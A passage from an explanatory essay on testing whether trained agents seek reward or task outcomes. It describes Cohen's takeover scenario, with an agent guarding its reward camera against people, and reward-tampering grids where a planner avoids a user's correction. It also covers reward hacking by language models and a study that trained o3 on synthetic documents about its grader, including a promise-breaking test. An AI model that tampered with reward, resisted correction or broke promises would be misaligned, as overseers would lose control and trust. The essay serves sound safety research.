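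4. It can test the models cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat weaker opponents, including people who try to stop it, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the test with the card. The last two matter because people would take the card away. To keep the camera pointed at a 1 forever, the agent would have to guard it against people, asteroids and cosmic rays. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Conversation that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave no energy for us to survive on.

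Cohen himself treats chess programs as an exception because the third assumption fails for them. "I get reward when I win at chess" is a much simpler model than one in which a computer on a planet simulates chess games and its output determines the reward. A chess agent would also struggle to test the second model, since it can only move pieces, so it would assume that reward comes from winning. By contrast, an agent that has to understand computers and cameras for its work needs most of the complicated model anyway.

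Designers might try to teach an agent that the camera doesn't matter by covering it a few times during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. But the agent could amend the camera model so that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen told Hear This Idea that enough such measures might make the camera model so complicated that the agent would dismiss it, and that he would like people to study this.

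*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* relies on complexity in a similar way. It describes an agent that tries to earn reward only within an episode, during which a human operator stays in a closed room with it. The agent penalizes models of the world that need more memory. A model in which the outside world affects the reward during the episode needs memory for both the room and the outside world, so a large enough penalty should lead the agent to reject it. The agent would then see no benefit in interfering with anything outside.

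The argument also requires an agent that observes its rewards and keeps learning from them. The Sokoban network from the previous section does neither after training, so it couldn't detect the change if someone started rewarding it for a picture of a finished level.

### Rocks and diamonds

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna ask which designs give an agent a reason to interfere with its reward. They separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and an agent could in principle use it to rewrite the scoring rule. A self-driving car that exploited a GPS fault to appear to be at its destination would leave the reward function intact but give it false inputs, as would an agent that held a card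 in front of its camera.

They analyze such cases by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path from the agent's action to its reward. Designers want that path to run through the state of the world. Tampering becomes possible when another path runs from the action through the reward function to the reward. Without such a path, the agent has no reason to tamper, and it may have none even when the path exists. In chess, no arrow leads from a move to the reward function, so a move can affect the reward only through the board.

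Their main example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step t it receives

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each Θ is set to +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by standing on a particular square. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the correct settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

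Suppose the settings start out correct and the agent is considering two plans. It could push a diamond into the goal area, where the diamond would stay for the last ten steps. Or it could first flip the setting for rocks to +1, then push in the diamond and two rocks, and all three would stay there for the last six steps.

A planner that maximizes future reward signals scores each future state S_t with the settings that will apply at that time, summing R(S_t; Θ_t). It values the honest plan at 10 × 1 = 10 and the tampering plan at 6 × 3 = 18, so it tampers. A planner that judges futures by its present reward function sums R(S_t; Θ_k), where k is the time of the decision. It also values the honest plan at 10, but it values the tampering plan at 6 × (1 − 2) = −6 because the present settings penalize rocks, so it leaves the settings alone. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement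 Learning* calls this second design current-RF (reward function) optimization and traces it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

Now remove the squares that flip the settings, which makes the grid a closed game. The settings never change, so Θ_t equals Θ_k at every step, and

R(S_t; Θ_t) = R(S_t; Θ_k)

for every state in every plan. The two planners give each plan the same total and choose the same moves. A programmer could build either scoring rule into a chess program, and nobody could tell which from its games.

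Everitt and colleagues also tested this in a version of the grid where the agent can push around the words that define the reward. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to change the reward and received more of it than a current-RF agent, which did not tamper and was much better at collecting diamonds. However, the standard agent trained in a grid where changing the reward increased what it received, so training reinforced pushing the words just as it reinforces pushing boxes in Sokoban. We can't infer from this result what an agent would do if it had trained in a closed game and then encountered such words for the first time.

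*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that what counts as tampering depends on which part of the environment we interpret as the reward function and on what the designers intended. The formal description of an environment therefore doesn't settle the question either. Someone who didn't know the designers' intentions could take the grid for an ordinary puzzle in which the player has to make the rocks valuable before collecting them.

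### When the reward function starts out wrong

An agent can interfere with its reward function without wanting more reward. In the original version of the example, the settings wrongly favor rocks at first, and a human user standing on the grid corrects them if the agent walks past. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* works out what three ideal planners would do.

| How the planner judges plans | What happens to the reward function | What it collects |
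|---|---|---|
| By future reward signals | It changes the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds | Rocks and diamonds |
| By the present reward function, expecting its later choices to follow any new settings | It avoids the user, so the settings stay wrong | Rocks |
| By the present reward function, planning as if that function would guide all its later choices | It lets the user correct the settings | Diamonds |

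A planner that expects its later choices to change has a reason to avoid the user, because a correction would lead it to collect diamonds, which is a loss under its present reward function. It resists correction to protect what it already values, whereas the planner that wants future reward changes the reward function to give more reward. To learn what an agent seeks, we therefore have to look at how it interferes, not just whether it does. In a grid with no user and no way to change the reward settings, all three planners would collect rocks.

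An agent that judges futures by its present reward function can still tamper with that function's inputs. In another version, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view. The unaltered reward function counts every diamond that appears in the goal area, including the fakes. The proposed remedy is to apply the function to the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, since an agent that remembered adding the fakes would not believe it had collected diamonds. This works only if the function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which may be hard when those beliefs are patterns of numbers in a network.

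### What does a reward predictor learn in a closed game?

Both analyses assume the planner's aims are known. Cohen's agent maximizes reward by definition, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* sets aside whether a trained network might acquire aims of its own. But a planner may learn what to count as reward, as MuZero does in Atari with its reward predictor. If such a predictor is trained only on closed games, its training data don't determine whether it follows the outcome or the reward signal.

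A predictor with two weights shows why. Let x be 1 if a level is finished and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if a light shows that the reward signal has arrived and 0 otherwise. The predictor computes w·x + v·y, with learned weights w and v. In training, the light comes on exactly when the level is finished, and the reward is then 1, so every prediction is correct as long as w + v = 1.

Ordinary gradient training changes both weights by the same amount at each step, because x and y are always equal. The difference between the weights never changes from what it was at the start. If they start at w = 0.3 and v = −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If they start the other way round, they end at 0.3 and 0.7. Both predictors are perfect in training, but they disagree once the light and the level come apart:

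| Situation | Predictor with w = 0.7, v = 0.3 | Predictor with w = 0.3, v = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Level finished, light off | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Level unfinished, light on | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A planner using the predictor on the left would finish the level, and one using the predictor on the right would go for the light. They differ only because of their random starting weights. A real network's design might consistently favor one input, for example the one that is easier to detect, but the games still wouldn't determine which. If training then included a few cases where the light was on, the level was unfinished, and the reward was 1, both predictors would move towards w = 0 and v = 1.

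Game-playing networks usually have no such light and see only the board, so their predictor will forecast a reward for every finished level, even when a fault has cut off the reward signal. We could call that output a mistaken prediction of reward or a correct report of the outcome. I doubt there is always a fact about which it is, because nothing in the network's training required the output to stand for reward rather than the outcome.

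The planner's behavior then depends on whether the network keeps learning. If it does, training corrects its predictions toward the reward it receives, so they will come to match that reward wherever the picture of the board gives the network enough information. If its weights are fixed, its predictions don't adjust and the planner keeps finishing levels. The same planner could therefore look outcome-seeking with fixed weights and become reward-seeking with further training.

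### Do trained agents maximize reward in this way?

Cohen's agent has a model of where its reward comes from and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that training does not generally produce agents that optimize reward, because reward only strengthens whatever computation led to it. An agent that had never thought about reward would have no models of where reward comes from, and so none to test.

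In his interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one new video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few attempts finding out what counts as success in the current game, so it must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. This is enough for Cohen's argument, because an agent that relies on an observation in this way may be able to interfere with it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* supports him by suggesting that training can produce an inner planner that optimizes reward. His reply is convincing for agents that must keep discovering what they are supposed to do. It is much less convincing for chess and Sokoban, where the goal never changes and a network can play extremely well without observing any reward.

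Cohen also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. He accepts that narrowly trained systems can be exceptions, but thinks the disagreement about them is mostly about wording. He says that a chess agent "believes reward comes from winning at chess", and he thinks this means the same as saying that it just wants to win.

A reward-seeking planner acts like an outcome-seeking one if no evidence could change its belief that reward comes from the outcome. Otherwise the two can act differently. Suppose a chess agent starts with odds of a million to one that reward depends on winning rather than on a computer's verdict. A fault then starts to reward some lost games, and each of these rewards is a thousand times as likely if reward depends on the verdict. After two such rewards the odds are even, and after three they are a thousand to one in favor of the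 verdict. A reward-seeking agent would now look for ways to trigger the fault, while an agent that wanted to win would keep trying to win.

The interviewer raises evolution as a possible counterexample, since many people don't aim at the genetic fitness it selected them for. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and works only through real lives. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted human desires to them. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world can instead train an agent on imagined situations, including ones where an old habit no longer brings reward. In principle, it could turn an agent that merely wins into one that seeks reward before winning and reward had ever differed in reality. But the model would have to predict reward correctly in those imagined situations. A model trained only on closed games would have no data on them, so the agent would be training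 on untested predictions.

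## What would a game that separates reward from outcome look like?

A researcher can turn Sokoban into a test that separates reward from outcome by adding a switch and a pair of doors. After ordinary training, the researcher gives the network a level where the first corridor forks. The left passage leads to four boxes and their targets, and the right passage leads to the switch. A door closes behind the player in either passage, so the network can't complete both. The reward function gives nothing for placing boxes or finishing the level. It gives 14 when the player steps on the switch, the same amount an ordinary level gives for placing four boxes and finishing. Each step still subtracts 0.1. Either passage takes 40 steps to complete, and the level ends when the player completes one.

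| What the player does | Boxes on targets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the boxes in 40 steps | 4 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Reaches the switch in 40 steps | 0 | 14 − 4 = 10 |
| Does neither for 120 steps | 0 | 0 − 12 = −12 |

A reward-seeking agent that knows what pays will take the right passage, and an outcome-seeking agent will take the left. An agent that follows a proxy will go wherever the proxy is. For the first section's network that heads for pink squares, the choice depends on how the researcher colors the level:

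| Agent | Pink targets, gray switch | Blue targets, pink switch |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Switch | Switch |
| Outcome-seeking | Boxes | Boxes |
| Heads for pink squares | Boxes | Switch |

The researcher needs both versions because the network that follows pink would look like an outcome-seeker in one and a reward-seeker in the other. Networks do learn such proxies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. In the blue version, a network that has only seen pink targets may also fail to recognize blue ones. Training with targets of many colors would solve this problem and remove the pink proxy, but the network could still learn another proxy, such as the targets' shape.

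The forked level doesn't distinguish an agent that pursues the reward signal from one that pursues whatever the reward function rewards, because the function now rewards the switch. To separate them, the researcher could keep the original reward function, disconnect its output from the agent, and have the switch send the agent a 14 instead. An agent that pursued whatever the function rewards would then go for the boxes.

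### What makes the test valid

The network's choice of passage tells us what it seeks only if the test meets six conditions:

1. Both options are reachable. If a wall blocked the switch, a reward-seeker would still solve the boxes, because finishing after 40 steps saves it the penalties for another 80. It would look like an outcome-seeker.
2. The agent is able to do both. A network that couldn't solve the boxes might take the switch for that reason alone.
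3. The agent can tell that reward and outcome have come apart. Otherwise a reward-seeker may solve the boxes because it still expects them to pay.
4. Training did not reinforce the choice. Otherwise the network may repeat a habit, and we would mistake the habit for a goal.
5. The options match in effort and novelty. Otherwise the network may choose the nearer or the more familiar one.
6. The result holds across training runs. Otherwise we may take an accident of one network's starting weights for a general fact about training.

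In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define an agent as having learned the wrong goal only if it could have achieved the intended one. When they turned one agent's view of its surroundings upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map, which revealed nothing about its goal. In the forked level, the researcher can check the agent's ability by blocking one passage at a time.

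Effort matters because the Sokoban network tends to choose whichever plan is closest to completion. If the switch were five steps away and the boxes needed 40, the network might go for the switch even if it doesn't seek reward. Novelty is harder to match. The network has pushed boxes in every level it has played, but it has never seen a switch, and it might ignore unfamiliar objects or be drawn to them. Replacing the switch with an equally unfamiliar object that gives no reward would show how much novelty affects the network's choice.

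Training runs can differ a lot even when only the random seed changes. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) reports that in one task, only 43 percent of the networks trained with the best settings reached top performance. If each run were equally likely to produce a reward-seeker or an outcome-seeker, three runs would all produce the same kind of agent one time in four, and ten runs would do so one time in 512.

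### How could the network know?

The hardest condition to meet is that the agent must be able to tell what gives reward. The Sokoban network's only input is the board, which doesn't show that boxes have stopped giving reward. Reward-seeking and outcome-seeking agents would therefore both go left, and the choice would be no more informative than solving an ordinary level.

Training the network on levels with the switch would teach it that the switch gives reward, but it would also reinforce stepping on the switch. In the policy update from the first section, (g − v)∇log π(a), suppose the network predicts a return of 2 and gets 10 after stepping on the switch. The update makes that step more probable, with a weight of 10 − 2 = 8, whether the network seeks reward or the task outcome. After enough such updates, the network will go to the switch out of habit.

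Training with the switch also makes the choice ambiguous. The task outcome is whatever the reward function rewards, so if it rewards stepping on the switch throughout training, having the player on the switch is a task outcome too. A network that went right could be seeking that outcome rather than reward, just as another network seeks boxes on targets.

Teaching the two tasks separately reduces the problem of habit. The network could practice boxes on levels without a switch, practice the switch on levels without boxes, and face a choice between them only in the test. Training would then never have reinforced choosing one over the other. But it would have reinforced both actions, and the network might follow the stronger habit. If it had trained on 900,000 levels with boxes and a thousand with switches, it would probably choose the boxes.

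We could tell a person that the boxes no longer give reward. The Sokoban network can't read, so it would need to get this information some other way during the test.

### Agents that receive reward as an input

Some networks receive their most recent reward as part of their input. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a network whose input at each step includes the current state, its last action, the reward for that action and whether the episode has ended. The network keeps its memory across several episodes of one task and loses it before the next task. Training aims to maximize total reward over all the episodes of a task. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the network therefore has to explore early to get more reward later. In one task, it searches a maze for a target that stays in the same place for several episodes, so the best strategy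 is to explore during the first episode and go straight to the target afterwards.

Wang and colleagues trained similar networks. In their simplest task, the network chooses between two slot-machine arms 100 times, and each arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability. After 20,000 training episodes, they froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new pairs of arms. It still learned which arm was better, using only its memory, and did so more efficiently than two standard algorithms. Without the reward input, it performed at chance.

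This dependence on the reward input does not show that the agent seeks reward, because a slot machine has no task outcome apart from the payment. Only the rewards distinguish the arms, so any agent trying to find the better arm would have to use them.

These networks can also give up reward for information, as the planner in Cohen's thought experiment did when it held a card in front of the camera. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, one of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount shows which arm gives 5. A random choice among the ten gives (5 + 9)/10 = 1.4 on average, while the eleventh gives 0.55. The trained network chose the eleventh arm first and then the arm that gave 5, for an average total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 over five choices.

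Their networks also behaved like planners in a test that neuroscientists use on people. The test has two actions and two places. Each action usually leads to a different place but sometimes to the other one, and one place gives a reward far more often. Suppose the network takes action 2, happens to land in the place that action 1 usually leads to, and gets a reward there. A learner that repeats whatever was rewarded will choose action 2 again, whereas a planner will switch to action 1. Wang and colleagues caution that the networks' planner-like choices could have other explanations.

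A network of this kind could learn during the test that putting boxes on targets no longer brings reward. Suppose it trains on Sokoban levels, playing each level five times in a row and keeping its memory between plays. Its input displays its last reward as a number. Each level has four boxes and eight possible target squares, only four of which count. In half the levels, a white border marks those four. In the other half, all eight squares look alike, and the network has to learn from the displayed rewards which ones count. Whenever a border appears in training, it matches the displayed rewards, and no training level contains a switch.

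For the test, the researcher freezes the weights and adds marked targets to the forked level. One passage is closed in the first episode and the other in the second, so the display shows the network zeros when it places the boxes and a 14 when it steps on the switch. Both passages are open in the last three episodes. By then the network has evidence of which action is rewarded, though training has never reinforced stepping on the switch or following the display when it conflicts with the border.

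If the network goes right, it may be seeking the displayed reward. But it may instead be using the display as evidence of what the task is, as it learned to do in half of its training levels, and inferring that the task is now to step on the switch. The researcher can make this second explanation less plausible by having the switch visibly break the display. In a practice room with boxes, stepping on the switch could fix the number at 14 for the rest of the episode, whether the player then pushes a box onto a marked target, pushes one off or stands still. A number that never changes carries no information about the task, so an outcome-seeker would have no reason to rely on it. But a small network might not detect that the display is broken, in which case an outcome-seeker could still look like a reward-seeker.

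The researcher would also have to check that the network uses the display. There are 70 ways to choose four squares out of eight, so a network that ignored the display would put its first four boxes on the right squares in only about one in 70 unmarked levels.

A network that receives reward as an input may not use it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit colored spheres in a certain order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner often showed it the right order. When a new partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its input showed every penalty. It got neither the reward nor the correct order, which suggests that it had learned to follow its partner.

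### Replacing a planner's reward predictor

With an explicit planner such as MuZero, a researcher could bypass the network's beliefs and replace the reward predictor directly. Suppose MuZero has learned Sokoban, and its new predictor gives 14 for the switch and 0 for the boxes, while its old value output still estimates 13 for positions on the way to the boxes. The search scores each line of moves by adding the predicted rewards along it to the value estimate at its end. Ignoring step penalties and discounting, a line that reaches the switch scores 14, so the planner goes right. If the search is too short to reach the switch, the right passage gets only its value estimate, perhaps 0, and the planner goes left toward the boxes.

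If the researcher also retrained the value output on the new rewards, the planner would learn to go right even with a short search. We can work out all of this from the code and the researcher's numbers, so the experiment would only confirm that the program maximizes its predictions. It wouldn't show whether training had taught the original predictor to follow the boxes or the reward signal. To find that out, the researcher would have to keep the original predictor and see what it predicts when the reward signal no longer matches the boxes.

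### Why harder levels and new rules are not enough

Researchers often test agents on harder levels, against stronger opponents or under new rules, but reward still follows the outcome in all of these tests. In losing chess, for example, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces, so reward-seekers and outcome-seekers who knew the rule would both give their pieces away. Such tests can show that an agent pursues a proxy, but they never make it choose between reward and outcome.

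An experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game, shows how much such a test can reveal. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random place in each level, where reaching it would still have given the reward. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the right end.

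| Test | Option | Task outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun with the coin moved | Touch the coin | Yes | Yes |
| CoinRun with the coin moved | Run to the right end | No | No |
| Forked Sokoban | Solve the boxes | Yes | No |
| Forked Sokoban | Step on the switch | No | Yes |

An agent seeking the coin would have gone to it, and so would an agent seeking reward that had learned that the coin gave reward. Running past the coin is therefore evidence against both explanations and for a proxy goal, such as moving right.

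Other researchers found much the same. Shah and colleagues found that the ten networks they trained earned almost as much with an invisible coin as with a visible one, so the networks were probably hitting the coin by accident on their way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report in *CoinRun* that their agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent. They think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and obstacles. In one level, their agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

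Someone who thinks the agents seek reward could reply that the agents believed the reward was at the right end. In Langosco and colleagues' test, the agents saw only the current picture, had no memory and received no reward as input, so they could not have learned otherwise. The test therefore does not meet the condition that the agent can tell which outcomes are rewarded, and its result is weaker evidence against reward-seeking than it first appears.

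A further experiment by Langosco and colleagues makes this reply less convincing. They let the agent pass through the wall at the right end. If it believed that reward lay just before the wall, it should have stopped there or come back, but it kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The network's value output, its estimate of return, was highest near the wall, so the agent was moving away from the place it rated best. A visible coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. One could still say the agent believes that reward lies ever further to the right, but that belief would predict the same behavior as a tendency to move right.

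Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels made agents go for it much more often. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level. More varied training can therefore remove a proxy. But when the improved agent runs to the coin, we again can't tell whether it seeks the coin or the reward, because it gets both.

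### Outcome devaluation in rats

Psychologists faced a related problem with animals. A hungry rat trained to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or only out of habit. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two explanations by making the food unpleasant after training, a method now called outcome devaluation.

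Their rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another food regardless of what they did. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the lever's food and the other an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by injecting rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, around the time they eat the food. The rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. Those with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the others.

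Both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong, so illness in general can't explain the difference in pressing. The lever delivered no food during the test because a rat that got the unpleasant food after each press could have learned from that to stop. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* explains that withholding the food ensures that rats rely on what they already know about their actions and the value of the results.

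Devaluation changes how much the rat values an outcome, while the forked Sokoban level changes whether the outcome brings reward. Adams and Dickinson's rats never had to choose between reward and outcome, because the food was both the outcome of pressing the lever and the reward for it. Their experiment tests whether behavior depends on the outcome's current value, so it can rule out habit but can't separate reward from outcome.

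The same method could help with networks trained with a switch. Suppose such a network receives reward as an input, and the researcher freezes its weights. In a room containing only the switch, the researcher shows it that stepping on the switch now reduces its reward by 14. Later in the same series of episodes, the researcher presents the switch again with the display off. If the network still steps on the switch, and other tests show that it retains information about the loss, it is probably acting from habit.

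An animal may also need to experience the change before it acts differently. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a dispute over whether rats have to taste a food again after the illness before they press less for it. Earlier studies by Balleine and Dickinson suggested that they do, but Robert Rescorla found an effect without a second taste.

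Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. They then made some rats ill soon after drinking it and others six hours after. The next day, the rats that had become ill sooner performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In a further experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again after the illness also performed the first action less. A network might likewise enter the left passage as usual and then leave the boxes alone. A researcher should therefore record what the network does throughout the level as well as which passage it enters.

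The amount of training matters too. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after much longer training, when pressing has become a habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats responded to devaluation after 16 sessions, but not after two or eight sessions or after extended training. Networks may not change in the same way, but the Sokoban network had trained for two billion steps. A researcher could save copies of such a network during training and run the test on each one to see whether its choice changes as training continues.

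## What have experiments that separate reward from outcome found?

Researchers have tried to separate reward from outcome in small networks and in a language model, a version of OpenAI's o3. The small networks failed at their task and collected less than half of the available reward. As training went on, the language model increasingly chose whatever it believed would be rewarded.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced some of the first environments for such tests. They are small grid games in which the agent receives one score while the researchers keep a second, hidden score for what they really want. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated world that contains the devices through which an agent gets its feedback, so the agent can tamper with them. But training in such games reinforces tampering, so an agent that tampers may only be following a habit.

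Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the gridworlds as text so that language models could play them. Even without training on the games, the models got high visible scores and poor hidden ones. Reinforcement learning widened the difference, because the models settled on strategies with high visible scores before discovering safer ones. But a model that can't see the hidden score may not detect that its strategy lowers that score.

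### A button that satisfies the agent's needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small networks on DoorKey, a grid game in which the player picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of nearly 1, reduced slightly for each step taken. The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing.

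The squares of the three needs add up to a total called the drive, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent receives the amount by which the drive has fallen, or loses the amount by which it has risen. Over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, as they did for the bonus for pawns in chess, and leave

drive at the start − drive at the end.

The drive can't fall below zero, so the needs can never bring the agent more than 0.75 in an episode.

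One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In some training runs, Metoyer made it a reset button that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it on the first step gives the full 0.75 immediately. The agent receives the needs as part of its input, so it can see what the button does to them.

Without the reset, 71 of 80 training runs produced an agent that solved DoorKey, compared with only 2 of 80 with the reset. In a second game, where the player must unlock a door and pick up a ball, all 20 runs succeeded without the reset and none of 20 succeeded with it.

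### Why this is not reward maximization

These agents could press the button and then solve the level, so they did not have to choose between the easy reward and the task, even though they may look as if they preferred the reward. In the middling level, the shortest solution takes 17 steps. An agent that pressed the button once and then followed that route would get about 0.75 + 0.97 = 1.72 before discounting, minus a little for the needs that grew back on the way. An agent that never reached the goal could get at most 0.75.

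Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each game. The best solutions that used the reset had a discounted return of at least 1.46 on every layout, while the trained agents got about 0.7. An agent that maximized reward would have pressed the button once or twice and walked to the goal.

The agents didn't learn to seek the button either. By the end of training, they pressed it on 6 to 27 percent of steps, depending on the setting, while an agent acting at random would press it on 14 percent. Their other choices were also close to random. Nearly all of them had reached the goal by chance early in training, but of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had ever partly learned to reach it reliably.

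Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that moves at random will press the button often enough to keep its needs low, so it collects most of the 0.75 without learning anything. The frequent small rewards for pressing may then outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal.

The effect of penalizing each press also shows how far the agents were from maximizing reward. Metoyer calculated the best policy for a smaller version of the game with only two of the needs.

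| Cost of each press | Runs that solved DoorKey | Share of steps spent pressing | Best policy in the smaller game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | Press once, then reach the goal |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | Press once, then reach the goal |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | Reach the goal without pressing |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | Reach the goal without pressing |

The best policy reaches the goal whatever the penalty for pressing. The trained agents reached it reliably only when the penalty was large, so the size of the penalty affected what they managed to learn.

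A related failure occurred without any button. When the needs grew quickly, nine of ten runs produced agents that repeatedly picked up the key and dropped it. These agents had an average return of −0.94, although on every layout some route to the goal would have returned at least 0.97. Their behavior resembles greed for reward because each pickup relieves a need, but the other two needs rose almost to their maximum in the meantime.

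The experiment is a weak test of what the agents sought. The button was available throughout training, so training reinforced pressing it. Pressing it took one action, while reaching the goal took about 17, and most of the agents couldn't solve the level at all. The many training runs make it very unlikely that unlucky starting weights caused this failure, but a failure to learn doesn't show whether the agents preferred reward or the outcome.

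### A reward that had never met the button

A designer might hope that a reward chosen for its good results would hold up better. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used an automated search to find one. Each candidate reward had four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or box. Twelve numbers set how much each need mattered, how far it fell when relieved, and how fast it grew back. The search tried 240 candidates and favored those that helped agents learn two games, neither of which had a reset button.

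Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with one of the winning rewards. Without a reset, their success rate averaged 83 percent over all of training, and all 20 runs solved the game. With a reset, the average was 14 percent, and 4 runs solved it. Agents that had no needs and received only the reward for the goal averaged 29 percent.

The button raised the reward these agents got from their needs by only 0.045 per episode, from 0.592 without the reset to 0.637 with it, while most of them lost a reward of nearly 1 for reaching the goal. By the end, they pressed the button on 8 percent of steps, again less often than chance.

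Metoyer added the button to the reward function but retrained the agents from scratch with it present, so it was not new to them. To find out what an agent trained without a working reset would choose, a researcher would have to freeze the agent's weights before switching the reset on. The agents trained without a reset could press the same button, but it did nothing, and by the end of training they pressed it only about once in 25,000 steps, so they would hardly ever have discovered that it had started to work. The researcher would first have to show them that it worked, and the same difficulty arose with the Sokoban network.

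### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

Separating reward from outcome is easier with language models because they can learn from text what is rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this to test whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, ran the study on checkpoints (saved copies) of o3. The checkpoints came from a training run that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

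The simplest approach would be to state in the prompt what the grader rewards, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or think it is a test. In one example, the newer model GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of articles, memos, manuals and transcripts that treat an invented claim as true, such as that OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code. They then trained the model to predict this text, as in ordinary language-model training. The documents describe the grader's preferences but never show an AI model acting on them, because the model might then simply imitate what it had read.

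One set of documents isn't enough, because the model may draw further conclusions from it. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it read that European law required a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a model that reads about the grader's tastes may assume that users share them and follow them for the users' sake.

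To prevent this, each set of documents gives the grader and another party opposite preferences. The researchers train two copies of the model. In the first copy's documents, the grader wants single quotes and the users want double quotes. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. If R is the share of answers with single quotes, the measure is

R(grader wants single, users want double) − R(grader wants double, users want single).

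If the first copy uses single quotes 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that follows the users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap of about zero. Because both copies start from the same model, any existing tendency to use single quotes cancels out.

Højmark and colleagues did this for three matters of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which they included because the model was unlikely to care about it. They trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor over each of the other three parties grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. The growth was clear on short programming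 exercises but mixed on some of the longer tasks.

### A promise that blocks the task

Coding style has no right answer, so the researchers also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model has a programming task that it can complete only with a certain editing tool. To get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. It can then break the promise and complete the task, or keep the promise and admit that it can't finish the task.

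One copy read that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other read the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
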